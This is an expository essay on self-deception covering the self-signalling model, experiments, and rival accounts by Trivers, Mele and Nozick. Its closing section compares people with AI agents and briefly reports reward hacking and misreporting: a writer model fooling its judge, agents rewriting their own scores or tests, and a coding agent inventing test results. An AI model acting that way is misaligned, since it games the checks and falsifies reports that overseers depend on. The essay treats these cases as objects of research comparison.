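*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) models a person mathematically as two cooperating parts, an actor and an interpreter. The actor chooses what to do or say. The interpreter watches the action, infers what the person is like, and produces a matching feeling of satisfaction or worry. The interpreter aims only to judge correctly, but the actor wants a good judgement, if possible a better one than the person deserves.

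Let x be the action and θ a personal characteristic that people care about but can't observe by introspection, such as how sensitive they are to cold. The actor chooses x to maximise

u(x, θ) + λ × Σ v(θ′) × p(θ′ | x).

The first term is the ordinary benefit or harm of the action, given the true θ. In the second term, p(θ′ | x) is the probability that the interpreter assigns to each possible value θ′ after seeing the action, and v(θ′) is how good it would feel to discover that value. The weight λ determines how much this feeling matters. The second term is an internal signal, and the interpreter is the check that produces it.

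The result depends on whether the interpreter knows that the actor wants to look good. In the "face-value" version, the interpreter assumes that the action shows the person's true characteristics. In the "rational" version, it knows the actor's motive and discounts the action accordingly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the water for an extra 20 seconds causes a student 2 units of discomfort, that being certain of having a healthy heart would be worth 10 units, and that λ is 1.

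| | Face value: belief in a healthy heart | Total | Rational: belief in a healthy heart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in longer | 80% | 8 − 2 = 6 | 50% | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Stops when it hurts | 30% | 3 | 10% | 1 |

The student stays in longer either way. In the rational version, this doesn't raise the student's confidence, because the interpreter expects everyone to hold on and the belief stays at 50%. But giving up early would be convincing bad news. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec use this to explain why people keep repeating claims they don't really believe. They describe a doctoral student with little to show for about six years of work who announced that she would finish within the year. When a friend laughed and said she never would, she threw a glass of sherry at him.

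They tested the model on 85 students at Princeton, none of whom could read Korean. In the first phase, each student classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or "female-like" and earned two cents whenever the answer matched the majority of an earlier group. In the second phase, the students guessed the sex of each character before it appeared and then classified it again, earning two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification. The characters came in random order, so the guesses could be right only by chance. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all.

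Some students could also win $40 for being among the three best at guessing, and others for being among the three best at classifying. Misclassifying a character could not make an earlier guess correct, so self-deception never earned students money and could only make them feel that they were doing well. In the model, a correct guess is worth a and a correct classification is worth c. In the extreme case where the student is certain that the guess was wrong and the interpreter is rational, confirming the guess forfeits c but keeps the believed chance of a correct guess at one half instead of zero, which is worth λ × a/2. The student therefore confirms the guess when λ > 2c/a, and a prize for guessing lowers this threshold.

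Mijović-Prelec and Prelec allowed for ordinary changes of mind by comparing changes that made the guess look right with changes that made it look wrong.

| $40 prize for the best | Changed to agree with the guess | Changed to disagree with the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifiers | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| guessers | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

Changes against the guess became rarer, so the prize for guessing did not simply make students careless about classifying. Carelessness should have made both kinds of change more common. The 30 students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate in the first phase, at 66.2%, and fell to 62.8% in the second. That is about three and a half fewer correct answers, or seven cents. The experiment therefore shows that people will give up a little money to deceive themselves, but not whether they would give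 up more.

Students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess. Those with a strong bias did not, although they lost some confidence when they admitted a mistake. The estimated benefit was greatest for students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people can overlook a success rate a little above half but find one near 80% too high to believe. This explanation matches the two versions of the model, but they inferred awareness from the confirmation rate rather than measuring it.

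### Three rival explanations

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. A person who believes a lie doesn't have to hide any knowledge of the truth and so gives fewer signs of lying. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops this theory, and *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) reports some support for it. After participants completed a difficult task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Even in private, these participants reported more confidence in their performance than the rest did.

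The theory also implies that self-deception should take less mental effort than lying. In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), participants who had used an answer key and then predicted their next scores rated their mental load at 34 on average. Participants who had a chance to lie about their scores rated it at 62, and a control group at 29. But the group that could lie also had to mark and add up their own answers, which may account for some of the extra effort.

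The main objection to Trivers is that people also deceive themselves when there is nobody to persuade. The students in the cold water had nothing to gain from convincing the experimenters that their hearts were healthy. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec add that the theory predicts people will be unaware of their own motives and untroubled, whereas self-deceivers are often anxious and touchy, like the student with the sherry. The experiment on persuasion shows that a wish to convince others can increase self-deception, but not that self-deception evolved for that purpose.

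In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that people deceive themselves if a wish biases how they treat evidence and this leads them to a false belief, when the evidence they have favours the opposite belief. He rejects the comparison with lying. A liar knows the truth and intends to hide it, so people who lied to themselves would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and fall for a trick they knew they were playing. Mele argues that self-deception requires neither.

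Such biases are easy to find. In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little, but the men showed no such pattern. The heavy caffeine users may have read the article more critically or less carefully, so they could have doubted the claim without first believing it and then talking themselves out of it.

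Mele interprets the cold-water experiment similarly. In his view, the students' wish for a healthy heart led them both to try to change the result and to believe that they weren't trying. People can act for a reason without recognising it. For example, someone might enrol in law school to win her parents' love while believing that she simply wants to be a lawyer.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this explanation attributes too much to the wish. In the cold-water experiment, the wish would have to do more than bias how students read the evidence, because the students produced the evidence themselves. Whatever made them hold on for longer must have registered the point at which they would normally have stopped. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also describe a patient who seemed unaware of things on the left after a stroke. When there was no target to find, the patient searched for a while before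 saying no. When the target was on the left, the patient also said no, but as quickly as when detecting a target on the right, which suggests that some part of the brain had found it. In a similar experiment, people failed to recognise their own recorded voices but reacted to them physically. Mele answers that such a reaction may fall short of belief. The dispute is partly about how much a hidden process must do to count as belief.

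A third explanation is that people avoid information they expect to dislike. Some people at risk of a serious disease don't get tested and remain optimistic about their health. Chance and colleagues mention a comparison with junk mail, which people can throw away after seeing only the envelope. Avoidance explains how someone can stay ignorant without first learning the truth, and it doesn't require a divided mind. But it can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the self-deception experiments already had the unwelcome information. They knew they had used an answer key, and they looked over the next quiz before predicting their scores.

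### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people care about more than how they feel about themselves, though these experiments could suggest otherwise. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they would think it was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it.

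Most people do refuse when researchers describe the machine in this way, but they may have other reasons, such as distrust of the technology or attachment to the life they know. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay when told that their real life was in a prison, compared with about half when told nothing about their real life or told that they were really a rich artist in Monaco.

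About half of people said they would give up a familiar life without knowing what the real one was like, which is hard to explain if they valued only experience. But far more should have chosen to leave if they valued contact with reality above everything else. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine, and much more willing to take one that improved their abilities. Together, these answers suggest that many people value reality to some extent, along with comfort and familiarity, although the choices were all hypothetical.

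Someone who refuses the machine and the realistic agent that rejects a utility function that always returns 1 both use their present values to judge a future in which they would be perfectly satisfied. The rats never faced this choice, because they had already felt the current before they began to work for it. A person who would refuse the machine in advance might still find it hard to leave once inside.

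### Comparing people with artificial agents

Language models that write answers in one step and judge them in another have a division much like the one between actor and interpreter. In Zhou's experiment, the writer learned to produce wrong answers that convinced the judge, and the judge made no allowance for this, much like the interpreter that takes actions at face value. A judge modeled on the rational interpreter could discount answers that training gives the writer an incentive to produce. But the discount would have to be large enough. In the human model, even a fully informed interpreter doesn't remove the incentive to act in ways that look good, because honesty about a bad result still leaves the actor worse off.

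People have much less write access to their internal signals than many artificial agents do. A student can't just decide to be confident that their heart is healthy, and has to produce some evidence, such as a longer time in cold water. Gaming and bypassing are therefore the natural human comparisons. The cleaning robot that writes a zero into its own memory has no everyday human equivalent. The rat with an electrode comes closer, but it could only press a pedal that someone else had connected.

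People also get corrected more often than artificial agents do. A person who overestimates their ability will usually take another test, and in the 2015 study two honest scores were enough to remove most of the error. An artificial agent gets this kind of correction only if its designers provide it. The Atari-playing agents that wrote their own tests had no such correction, so their self-scores could stay nearly perfect while they played badly. A false record in an agent's memory can have the same effect as the answer key had on the students, who treated their scores as their own. The coding agent that invented test results went on to treat its program as tested.

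Intent is the hardest feature to compare. Mele's account is the easiest to apply to machines, because a biased process can produce a flattering result without any plan to deceive, as Eurisko's rating system did. Researchers can usually take a person's motive for granted, since almost everyone wants a healthy heart, but they can't assume that a language model wants a high score. They could use Ward and colleagues' test of intention on both, guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, they could tell the students before the second trial that a scan had already shown their hearts to be healthy. Students who then took their arms out at the usual time would have been holding on for the sake of the diagnosis. Researchers could repeat such a trial on a model thousands of times from exactly the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.
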